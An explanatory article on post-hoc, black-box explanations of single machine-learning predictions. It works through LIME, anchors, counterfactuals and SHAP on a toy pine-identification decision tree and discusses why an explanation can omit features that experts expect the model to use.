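# Black-box explanations of single predictions, and why they can clash with what experts know

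## Explaining one prediction from outside the model

Machine-learning models help banks decide on loans, hospitals monitor patients and naturalists identify plants. Many of these models are black boxes: people can see their inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. Since the late 2000s, researchers have developed general methods for explaining a single output of such a model without examining its inner workings. Broadly, these methods involve repeatedly changing the input, checking whether the output changes, and working out from the pattern which parts of the input mattered.

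*Black-box access* means being able to send a model inputs and read its outputs, and nothing more. An explanation is *post-hoc* if a separate procedure produces it after training without changing the model. It is *local* if it concerns one prediction rather than the model's behaviour in general. The usual form is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature (each separate piece of information the model receives) a number measuring how much it contributed to the prediction.

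*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced a widely used method called LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation is a short list of symptoms: sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu. LIME's inventors were relying on her to do so, because people can use their prior knowledge of a field to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasons for it. This is harder when the list leaves out something the doctor considers essential.

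### A pine model that ignores bark

A small example of such an omission comes from Tim Kellogg, in *LLMs are Interpretable* (October 2023), an essay by a practitioner who had worked with explainable machine learning for years. His model is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, and its one job is to tell whether a tree is a loblolly pine. The first question is whether the needles grow in bunches of two or more. If they do, the next question is whether they are at least two inches long, and the output is "loblolly" only if they are. If the needles do not grow in bunches, the next question is whether the tree has cleaved bark. Both answers to that question lead to "not loblolly". So the bark question is there in the drawing and does no work, and the whole model comes down to this:

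loblolly = bunched AND long

Suppose someone with only black-box access to this model wants to know why it labelled a specimen with bunched four-inch needles and cleaved bark a loblolly. They resubmit the specimen with one-inch needles, and the label changes. It also changes when they restore the length and make the needles single. When they change only the bark, the label stays the same. Three yes-or-no features allow only eight combinations, so they can try them all. The model labels two of the eight as loblolly, and those two differ only in their bark.

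SHAP is a family of attribution methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Kellogg expects that SHAP would rank needle length first here and the number of needles in a bunch second, and would give bark no importance. He reasons this out and doesn't report running the software. The order of the first two is open to doubt, since an AND treats its two inputs alike and the ranking depends on which other trees the specimen is compared with. But he is right that bark has no influence on this model's output.

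Kellogg's reaction to the missing bark is "Honestly, that's crap." Bark is one of the most important things he looks at when he identifies a tree, and he is losing trust in a model that does not use it. He drew the decision tree himself and understands why it leaves bark out, but that did not make him any happier with the omission. He even offers a statistical reason for starting with the number of needles, which splits the pine species fairly evenly, although it is the hardest trait for a person to observe. He is more tolerant of an outright error, in which the decision tree would label an Eastern white pine a loblolly because white pines have four-inch needles in bunches of five. He calls that okay because one can see why it went wrong.

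He writes that he had seen the same thing in medicine. Experienced nurses quickly lost trust in a prediction about their patient if the explanation did not match their experience, even when the prediction was the same, and even when the model had a record of high performance.

Both stories are one practitioner's testimony. The pine model is an invented illustration, and the essay gives no count of the nurses, no description of the model they used and no comparison with nurses who saw no explanation. It is a good reason to go looking for studies, and it cannot replace them. (Kellogg's larger argument, that language models are a better source of explanations, is a separate matter.)

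### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model does, and *plausible* if it agrees with what a knowledgeable person expects. The zero for bark in the pine model's explanation is faithful but implausible. An explanation that gave bark a large share of the credit would have matched Kellogg's expectations but misdescribed the model.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) write that researchers often confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness to the model, which they consider dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong account of how the model arrived at it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation like this may be the worst kind, because the judge has no reason to question it.

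They also use a thought experiment to show why users' success does not measure faithfulness. A system answers questions about a text and highlights some words as its supposed reasons. The highlights fall on random content words when the answer is right and on random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People will do better with the highlights than without them, because a highlighted comma makes them suspicious of the answer. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

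Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in tests of faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. That is right for the large models they have in mind. The pine tree is an exception, because anyone can read the drawing and check the zero against it. With a real black box, an expert who finds that the explanation leaves out a feature she expected cannot tell whether the model ignores the feature or the model uses it and the explanation is wrong.

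### Why anyone would explain from the outputs alone

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes models that are too complicated for any human to understand, as deep neural networks tend to be, from models that are opaque because their owners keep them secret. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors, but according to Rudin the seriousness of the current crime does not affect the score. Judges have to account for it themselves, and she thinks many of them may not know this. They have no explanation of the score that would reveal the omission.

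Other writers make finer distinctions than Rudin. *How the machine thinks* adds a form of opacity that comes from technical illiteracy, and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) treats opacity as a continuous spectrum that depends partly on what the observer already knows. Rudin's division is still mostly enough for choosing a remedy. An owner can end a model's secrecy by publishing it, but publishing the millions of numbers inside a neural network would not help most readers understand it.

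The first advantage of a method that needs only outputs is that it works in either situation. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the fullest case for such methods, called "model-agnostic" because they work with any kind of model. Developers can pick whichever model predicts best and replace it later, while users keep reading explanations in the format they know. Two very different models can be compared. The explanation can also use terms that people understand when the model's own inputs are unreadable, such as words in place of the strings of numbers that encode them.

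They demonstrate this by giving the sentence "This is not bad" to a simple word-counting model and a neural network. Each explanation is a bar chart of word weights. For the neural network, "not" and "bad" both get positive weight, because only the two together make the sentence favourable. A reader who knows English but not the method might well object to seeing "bad" listed as a sign of approval.

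Methods that work from outside the model can rarely try every combination of features. The pine model had only eight, but thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion, so the methods test a sample. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, lists the resulting sampling variability as a drawback, since a second run on the same prediction can give somewhat different numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Local explanations may be inconsistent with one another, because a flexible model can use a feature differently from case to case, and it is hard to combine many of them into a picture of the whole model. The methods also cannot supply the exact explanations that some legal or ethical settings may demand. It is also harder to act on what one learns. A forester who wants bark in the model can see from the explanation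 that it is missing, but the explanation does not give her a way to add it.

Rudin goes further, arguing that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. This is hard to dispute if the explanation is a simplified copy of the entire model, but less convincing if it is a narrow claim about one prediction. For example, "Changing the bark would have made no difference" is exactly true of the pine model, even though it describes only a small part of the model's behavior.

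This reply does not answer Rudin's second point, that two models can agree on nearly every output and still rely on different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin answers that COMPAS may well have used age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data, and not race itself. ProPublica worked from a record of past scores. Someone who could resubmit a defendant's data with one entry changed would have been better able to tell which features COMPAS used. This is the main argument for methods that alter inputs over methods that only study past outputs.

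Some post-hoc explanations require access to the model's internals. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a popular way of making heatmaps, pictures that colour in the regions of an image that counted towards a neural network's answer. The calculation uses gradients, which measure how strongly the score for an answer responds to small changes at a late stage of the network. Computing them requires the network's internals, so Grad-CAM is not a black-box method. A black-box method can produce a similar picture. LIME can also highlight patches of a photograph, but it finds them by greying out patches and resubmitting the result.

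Many user studies of trust show participants heatmaps like Grad-CAM's. A radiologist who sees colour in the wrong part of a scan reacts to the picture regardless of how the software produced it, so her reaction is also relevant to black-box explanations. But these studies don't help explain why a black-box method left a feature out.

### From printed rules to altered inputs

Explanation facilities predate today's black-box models. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, used rules supplied by human experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, a revised version of a 1977 paper, describes how a doctor could type WHY when the program requested a fact, or HOW to learn where a conclusion came from. If the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, WHY displayed an English translation of the rule that required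 the answer. These explanations came from inside the program, since they showed the rule it was using. The paper says an explanation facility should also handle questions about why the system did not use a certain piece of information, which is what Kellogg asked about bark some 45 years later.

Doctors told researchers they wanted such facilities. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe had 146 physicians rate the importance of various abilities in a computer consultant, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions scored highest, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. Simulating physicians' thought processes scored 0.64, so these doctors cared much more about getting reasons than about having a program that thought as they did. The sample leaned towards physicians interested in medical computing, since 85 of the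 146 had signed up for a course on it. The physicians were also reporting what they expected to want, which may differ from how they would react to an explanation they found odd.

Models that learn from data often have no rules a person can read. One response, which Ribeiro and colleagues trace to Craven and Shavlik (1996), was to fit a readable model that approximates the opaque one as a whole. For explaining single predictions, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, knew of two earlier general methods, both from 2008. These methods varied one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction changed, which fails when either of two features is enough to produce the result. In "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so both look irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead considered features in combination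 and divided the credit among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. They sampled the combinations because their number doubles with every added feature. They had medicine in mind, where practitioners were reluctant to use machine-learning models even though the models often performed better.

LIME followed in 2016. It explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around that one case. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods, including Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling approach, all explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from the features. The six methods need very different levels of access to the model. Two work through the layers of a neural network and another requires retraining the model many times, while LIME and the sampling approach can treat the model as a black box.

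## Explaining with a simple local model, a rule or a changed input

A model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on this. It fits a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the opaque one only near that case, and presents the surrogate's weights as the explanation. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025, many of which proposed changes to the method.

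Two other kinds of explanation need only the same access to the model. An *anchor* is a rule that is enough to produce the prediction with a stated reliability. A *counterfactual* is a small change to the case that would change the prediction. All three kinds leave out bark when they explain the pine model, and they can also leave out features that a model does use.

### How LIME builds an explanation

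LIME starts by describing the case as a set of on/off switches that a person can understand. In a text, each switch is a distinct word. In a photograph, it is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and in a table it is a trait, such as "bunched needles" or "needles between three and five inches long". All the switches are on for the original case. The model may work with very different inputs, so the software has to convert each set of switches back into something the model accepts. For switches that are off, it deletes the words, paints over the patches, or replaces the traits with other values.

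The software then turns switches off at random, sends the altered versions to the model and records the outputs, usually the probability of the label being explained. The standard software for text and tables makes 5,000 queries. Ribeiro and colleagues report that this many queries took under three seconds for a model of 1,000 decision trees, and that explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

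A version with one word missing is better evidence about the neighbourhood than a version with half the text missing. LIME therefore gives each altered version z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original case x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

This function is the *kernel*, and σ is its *bandwidth*, which sets how quickly the weight falls. The last step is to fit the surrogate, normally a linear model that multiplies each switch by a number and adds up the results. The whole procedure looks for the surrogate g, from a family of simple models, that minimises a sum of two terms:

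L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The loss L measures how badly g imitates the opaque model f on the altered versions. It adds up the squared errors, each multiplied by its kernel weight:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the set of switches that belongs to z. The complexity term Ω keeps the explanation short. In the original paper it is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, so K is a hard limit. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first choose K of them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then refit the weights of those K. The user sees a bar chart of the result, or the K highlighted patches.

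The LIME paper describes a model that sorts newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism and gets 94% of held-out messages right. LIME's explanation of one prediction contained the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Anyone can spot these odd words in the explanation, but in the bark example, only a reader who already expected bark would notice that it was missing.

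Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases that LIME cannot explain. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no set of patches will reveal this, because the tone covers the whole image. If the model's behaviour is far from linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. The researchers suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered versions and showing the user the result with the explanation.

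### Fitting the pine model

The pine model is small enough to work through by hand. Take a specimen with all three traits: bunched needles, long needles and cleaved bark. Turning a switch off gives the specimen the opposite trait. There are only eight combinations, so no sampling is necessary. The model's output is 1 ("loblolly") for the two combinations with bunched, long needles and 0 for the other six. The surrogate's weights depend on how much each combination counts:

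| Kernel weight with 0, 1, 2 and 3 traits changed | Bunching | Length | Bark | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | −0.444 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.0625, 0.00195 | 0.873 | 0.873 | −0.016 | −0.769 |

With equal weights, the surrogate is

score = −0.25 + 0.5 × bunched + 0.5 × long

The surrogate gives the original specimen 0.75, where the model's output is 1. It gives a tree with only one of the two needle traits 0.25 and a tree with neither −0.25, where the model's output is 0 both times. The surrogate explains two thirds of the variance in the model's outputs and misses the rest because a sum cannot reproduce an AND. A model that required bunched *or* long needles would get the same three weights, with an intercept of +0.25 instead of −0.25, so a bar chart of the weights would look identical for both models.

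The second row uses the standard kernel. If D is straight-line distance, D² is the number of changed switches, so each change multiplies the weight by the same factor, here one half. Bark still gets exactly zero.

In the third row, D is the number of changed traits, and the kernel squares it. Bark now gets a small negative weight, although the model does not use bark. Under this weighting, specimens with changed bark nearly always have their needles intact, so about 80% of them by weight come out as loblolly, against 48% of those with the original bark. The needle weights account for most of this difference, but the surrogate cannot fit the AND exactly, and a little of the misfit ends up in bark's weight. A limit of K = 2 would hide this error, while K = 1 would hide one of the two traits that decide the label.

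### When the weights track the model

Bark gets zero weight in the second row because the default version of LIME for tables gives zero weight, apart from sampling noise, to any feature the model does not use. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved this in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. Their proof needs a kernel that is a product of one factor per feature, as in the second row. It does not cover the version for text, whose kernel measures distance by the angle between two sets of switches and does not factor this way.

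*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that when the model is itself linear, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's true slopes, though the proportion can differ from feature to feature. In one test, the model had ten features but used only two, with slopes of +10 and −10. LIME gave these two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, and gave the other eight roughly zero. It found the right features and the right signs, but anyone comparing the weights would have thought the first feature mattered almost three times as much as the second.

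They then changed the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, and the second feature's weight dropped to zero, although the model still used the feature as much as before. This experiment used a slightly modified LIME that measures distance between the actual values. The default version divides each numerical feature into four ranges with equal shares of the data. For a linear model, the bandwidth has no effect on the default version's weights, but the number of ranges does. When Garreau and von Luxburg used five ranges in one of their tests, all ten weights fell to nearly zero.

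LIME compares a feature's average value in the case's own range with its average in the other ranges. Suppose a linear model relies heavily on needle length, and the specimen's needles are of medium length. With five evenly spaced ranges, the specimen falls in the middle one, so the two shorter ranges and the two longer ones balance out and length gets no weight. With four ranges there is no middle one, so length reappears in the explanation. A botanist who complained that length was missing from the five-range explanation would be right that length matters for identifying the tree, but wrong to conclude that the model ignores it.

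LIME has further problems with nonlinear models. For a model trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found that changing the bandwidth could turn a feature's weight from negative to positive. LIME can also give weight to a feature where the model's output is flat, because the default distance counts how many features fall in a different range but ignores how far away those ranges are. They still consider the default bandwidth for tables reasonable. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, are less satisfied with the default for text and know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one document, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2, which is close to the default of 0.25. However, they proved that LIME gives sensible weights for linear text models and simple decision trees.

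The colour used to cover parts of a photograph also affects the explanation. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) took a picture that a neural network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%, and divided it into eleven patches. LIME gave the two most important patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3. When Sokol and Flach covered everything except the top patch with each patch's average colour, as LIME does, the probability was still 77%. Uncovering the second patch raised it only to 81%, far less than a weight of 0.3 suggests. When they used solid black instead of average colours, the network's top prediction became "Siberian husky". Average colours leave many outlines visible, so a covered patch may still help the network recognise the dog.

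Amoukou and Brunel (2026) argue in *Regional Explanations* that LIME has trouble finding locally important features even without sampling error or correlated features. Their example is a model that switches between two formulas depending on the value of one feature. LIME's explanation of a case where one formula applies can give weight to features that appear only in the other.

The pine model shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose the bark question affected some labels, so that a tree with single needles counted as a loblolly if it had cleaved bark. Our specimen has bunched needles, so the decision tree never gets to the bark question. Yet with the halving kernel, LIME gives length 0.667, bark 0.333 and bunching zero. By Amoukou and Brunel's standard, the weight for bark is an error. But bark would decide the label if the needles were single, so it does affect how the model labels similar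 trees. The zero for bunching seems worse, since the decision tree checks bunching first. LIME gives it zero because changing the bunching alone makes no difference when the bark is cleaved. Whether LIME is wrong here depends on whether a local explanation should describe the steps the model took for this case or its behaviour on similar ones.

### Different runs, different explanations

Random sampling makes LIME's weights vary from run to run. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this the most frequent criticism of the method and adds that runs can even give conflicting results. Fixing the random seed makes the software repeat the same sample, but this only hides the problem. Averaging over many runs is a better remedy but requires many more queries. Knab and colleagues point out that a user who sees the explanation change cannot tell whether LIME or the model is unstable.

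If LIME sampled the eight pine specimens at random and weighted them equally, each trait's weight would have a standard error of 0.5/√n after n queries, which is 0.05 after 100 queries and 0.007 after 5,000. Bark would get a small positive or negative weight in almost every run, and more queries would shrink it.

More queries would not settle the order of bunching and length, because the model treats them identically and chance decides which comes first. With K = 1, half the runs would show only bunching and the other half only length. Two foresters who ran the same software on the same specimen could then disagree about which trait mattered, and each explanation would omit a trait the prediction depends on.

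*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures consistency by ranking the features in each run and averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of runs, where 1 means every run gives the same order. The pine model would score only about 0.75, even with a huge number of queries, because its top features are tied. A low score can therefore mean either that LIME needs more samples or that some features are equally important.

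Mathematical guarantees of stability are of little practical use. *GLIME* (2023) derives a sample size sufficient for LIME's weights to settle, but it grows at least sixteenfold with each added feature. The sample size in Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee for text grows more slowly with the number of words, but at the default bandwidth it contains a factor of e¹⁶⁰, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. Far fewer samples may be enough. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments with linear models of ten and twenty features, repeated 100 times, the weights from 5,000 samples matched the theory well.

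Two nearly identical cases can also get very different explanations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which methods that alter inputs were less consistent under small changes than methods that use gradients. Garreau and von Luxburg offer a possible reason. The default LIME for tables gives the same explanation, up to sampling noise, to all cases whose feature values fall in the same ranges, so a tiny change that moves a case across a boundary can change the explanation completely.

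### Anchors

An anchor avoids weights altogether. It is an if-then rule that the case satisfies, and that keeps the prediction the same in nearly all altered versions that also satisfy it. LIME's inventors proposed the method in 2018. The *precision* of a rule A is the probability that the model's output stays the same, given that A holds:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z )

The user sets a minimum precision, such as 95%. The software builds candidate rules one condition at a time, estimates their precision by querying the model, and looks for one that reaches the minimum. If several do, it chooses the one with the highest *coverage*, the share of all cases to which the rule applies.

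For the pine specimen, with all eight combinations equally likely, "bunched needles" has a precision of only 50%, since half the trees with bunched needles have short ones. Adding a second condition gives the anchor:

IF bunched AND long THEN loblolly (precision 100%, coverage 25%)

Adding cleaved bark would leave the precision at 100% and cut the coverage in half, so the method leaves it out.

That omission is harmless because the pine model ignores bark. Suppose a different model labels a tree a loblolly if it has at least two of the three traits. The rule above is a perfect anchor for this model too, even though bark counts as much as either needle trait. "Bunched AND cleaved bark" would be equally good, and the user sees whichever rule the search finds. But LIME with equal weights gives each of the three traits a coefficient of 0.5. An anchor only has to be sufficient for the prediction,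 so a trait missing from it may be one the model ignores or one the model uses but the rule doesn't need.

An anchor can leave out a trait that is essential to the pine model. Suppose that 96% of the bunched-needle trees in the comparison data have long needles. "Bunched needles" alone then has a precision of 96%, so a search that requires at least 95% can stop there. The rule does not mention needle length, yet shortening the specimen's needles would change its label. The stated precision is correct for trees like those in the data, but it is of little use to a forester examining an unusual tree.

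### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation works in the opposite direction. It looks for the altered case x′ that is closest to the original and gets a different output:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

A typical example is a bank telling a rejected applicant how much higher her income would have had to be. For the pine specimen there are two counterfactuals that change a single trait:

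If the needles were single, the label would be "not loblolly".

If the needles were shorter than two inches, the label would be "not loblolly".

Each counterfactual mentions only one of the two needle traits. Neither mentions bark, because changing it would not change the prediction. If the software shows only one counterfactual, which one it shows depends on how it measures distance. For a specimen with four-inch needles, someone has to decide whether shortening them by just over two inches is a bigger change than going from bunched to single needles, and nothing in the model determines the answer.

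Counterfactuals also leave out conditions that do not need to change. Suppose a model decides that a tree with long, single needles is not a loblolly. The smallest change that would make the model classify it as one is to bunch the needles. Long needles are just as necessary, but the explanation does not mention them because the tree already has them.

With the two-out-of-three model, changing the label of a specimen with all three traits requires changing two of them. Two of the three possible pairs include bark, but a user who sees only "if the needles were single and short" would conclude that bark does not matter. She would see that it does from a full list of the smallest changes. For the original pine model, bark would never appear in such a list. Explanations usually show only one or a few of these changes because the full list gets long when there are many features.

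Counterfactuals have the advantage that anyone with black-box access can check one with a single query. A counterfactual found by querying the model is true of the model, though it may describe very little of the model's behavior. LIME's weights, by contrast, describe a surrogate that may fit the model badly, and an anchor's precision is estimated from a sample.

### Rules and counterfactuals from one surrogate

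Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree keeps LIME's switches and sampling but replaces the linear surrogate with a small decision tree, which can cover several labels at once. LIME needs a separate surrogate for each label, so someone who wants to know why the network chose "Eskimo dog" over "Siberian husky" has to compare two sets of weights. The user can get several kinds of explanation from a single LIMEtree surrogate, including a picture of the tree, the importance of each feature, the rule that leads to the prediction, similar examples, counterfactuals, and answers to what-if questions.

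A decision tree suits the pine model well. With two questions, about bunching and length, it reproduces all eight outputs exactly, including the AND that the linear surrogate missed. The path to "loblolly" is the anchor described above, and the neighbouring branches give the two counterfactuals. A forester who wonders why bark is absent from the explanation can also ask about it directly and learn that changing it would not change the label.

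Sokol and Flach show that their surrogate tree can match the model perfectly, but only under certain conditions. If the model combines many features, the tree may have to be too large for anyone to read. If the user chooses a smaller tree, a counterfactual that is true of the tree may be false of the model, so she should run the changed case through the model before relying on it.

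## Dividing a prediction among features with Shapley values

LIME's weights depend on a kernel that someone has to choose. Methods based on the Shapley value instead start with the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output over many cases, and divide that difference among the features. The best known of these methods belong to the SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) family.

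In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture when what each member adds depends on who has already joined. Members join one at a time, and each member's share, called its Shapley value, is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every possible order. In an explanation, the members are the features, and a feature joins when its value becomes known.

Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. With M features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

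φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what learning feature i adds once S is known. The first is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The average is taken over reference data called the *baseline*, and different baselines can give quite different attributions for the same prediction.

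### The pine model's three traits

Suppose 80% of the reference trees have bunched needles, 60% have long ones, and the three traits are independent. The specimen has long, bunched needles and cleaved bark, so the pine model outputs 1, meaning "loblolly".

| Known about the tree | Model's average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.48 |
| Bunched needles | 0.60 |
| Long needles | 0.80 |
| Bunched and long needles | 1.00 |

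If bunching comes first, it adds 0.12 and length then adds 0.40. If length comes first, it adds 0.32 and bunching then adds 0.20. Averaging the two orders gives bunching 0.16 and length 0.36. Bark adds nothing wherever it comes in the order, so it gets 0. The three values sum to 0.52, the difference between this tree's output of 1 and the average output of 0.48.

Kellogg expected length to get more credit than bunching, and with these trees it does. If 60% of the trees had bunched needles and 80% had long ones, bunching would get more, because the rarer of two required traits gets more of the credit. If every tree had bunched needles and 60% had long ones, bunching would get 0 and length 0.40, although the model would still require both. If the baseline were a single tree with short, single needles, each trait would get 0.5.

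Kellogg was also right that bark gets zero, but his reason is mistaken. Bark gets zero because both answers to the bark question lead to "not loblolly". Kellogg writes that anything close to a loblolly would have branched off at the first question, so its bark never came up. But Shapley values depend on averages over the reference trees, not on one specimen's path through the decision tree, and a fifth of the reference trees have single needles and do reach the bark question.

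The difference appears when bark can change the prediction. Take the altered model from the discussion of LIME, in which a tree with single needles counts as a loblolly if its bark is cleaved, and suppose that half of all trees have cleaved bark. Before we know whether the specimen's needles are bunched, there is a 20% chance that they are single. In that case, learning that the bark is cleaved raises the chance of "loblolly" from one half to certainty, which adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the average prediction. Once we know that the needles are bunched, bark adds nothing. Bark comes before bunching in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is half of 0.1, or 0.05.

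Bark still gets credit, even though this specimen's path through the decision tree never reaches the bark question. Length keeps its 0.36, while bunching drops from 0.16 to 0.01. Bunching now gets less credit than bark, even though it is the trait at the top of the tree.

### What the formula guarantees

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The values must add up to the amount being divided. Two features that always add the same amount must get equal values. If the amount being divided is the sum of two others, each feature's value must be the sum of the values it would get from dividing those two separately. A feature that never adds anything must get zero.

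Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different list. *Local accuracy* is the requirement that the contributions sum to the model's output. *Consistency* means that if someone alters the model so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. They prove that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy both of these together with a condition they call missingness. LIME usually fails local accuracy, as it did for the pine specimen. (Missingness sounds like the rule about useless features but is much weaker. It only requires a zero for features that are absent from the simplified description of the case.)

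The axiom about features that never add anything is the most useful one for someone puzzled by a missing feature. It gives bark zero if adding bark never changes the average v, whichever other traits are already included. A model that ignores bark may or may not meet this condition, depending on how one takes the averages. The converse of the axiom does not hold, so a feature can get zero without being useless.

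### Estimating the values from queries

The formula needs v(S) for every set of features, but ordinary models can't run on a tree whose bark is left blank. KernelSHAP, the version that Lundberg and Lee designed for black-box access, fills in the missing features from the baseline. To find v for "bunched needles", the software takes the reference trees, gives each of them bunched needles, leaves their length and bark unchanged, runs the model on them and averages the outputs. The pine model classifies about 60% of these trees as loblolly, so v is 0.60.

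It then fits a linear surrogate to these averages. This is the same kind of regression that LIME uses, but with a kernel that Lundberg and Lee derived from the axioms. A set z in which |z| of the M features are known gets the weight

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ]

where C(M, |z|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite when no features or all of them are known, so the software treats those two cases as constraints: the surrogate has to start at the average output and finish at the actual one. Between the ends, sets with very few or nearly all features known count most. With ten features, a set with one known feature weighs 0.1 and a set with five weighs about 0.0014. LIME's weights simply shrink with distance from the case.

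With three traits, the six sets between the empty set and the full set all have the same weight, and the regression can be done by hand. Bunching alone adds 0.12 and length alone adds 0.32, but the values have to sum to 0.52. The remaining 0.08 appears only when both are present. The best fit splits it equally, which again gives 0.16 for bunching and 0.36 for length.

Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every set of features. The work doubles with each added feature, so with more than a few features the software samples the sets and the results become estimates. Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP needs fewer queries than earlier sampling methods for similar accuracy. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP software's rankings of features with exact ones for 3,200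 predictions by small decision trees on six datasets, using evenly distributed inputs for both. The two rankings agreed completely for 113 of the predictions.

### When features go together

KernelSHAP fills in the blanks in a way that breaks any correlation between the features. A reference tree may receive the specimen's needles but keep its own bark, even if such bark never occurs with those needles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, confirms that this approach is still the default. The alternative keeps the correlation by averaging only over reference trees that actually share the known traits. Researchers call the first version *interventional* and the second *observational*.

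Both ways give the same answer when the traits are independent. For an example where the answers differ, suppose half of all trees have loblolly needles and exactly the same trees have cleaved bark. One model uses only the needles, another uses only the bark, and a third averages the two. All three give the same output for every tree in the forest, so they are equally accurate. The specimen has both traits, and there is 0.5 to divide between them.

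| Model uses | Breaking the correlation: needles, bark | Keeping the correlation: needles, bark |
|---|---|---|
| Needles only | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Bark only | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Average of both | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

If we break the correlation between bark and needles, giving the reference trees cleaved bark doesn't change the output of the model that uses only needles, because the trees keep their own needles. If we keep the correlation, we average the output only over trees with cleaved bark. All of them have loblolly needles, so the average rises from 0.5 to 1. Bark therefore contributes 0.5 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25, even though the model has no access to bark.

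Keeping the correlation cannot distinguish these three models, because it uses only trees on which they agree. Sampling the features independently can, but it requires running the model on trees that do not exist. The model's output for a tree with loblolly needles and smooth bark may be an accident of training, and that output then affects the explanation of an ordinary pine.

### True to the model or true to the data

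The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defines it in a way that keeps the correlations between features, but because this is hard to compute, the paper suggests treating the features as independent as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is correct and the definition is wrong. In terms of causal inference, dropping a feature means intervening on the model's inputs, and an intervention breaks the link between that feature and the features it is usually correlated with. They worried that researchers who saw the approximation as a flaw were "improving" SHAP in the wrong direction.

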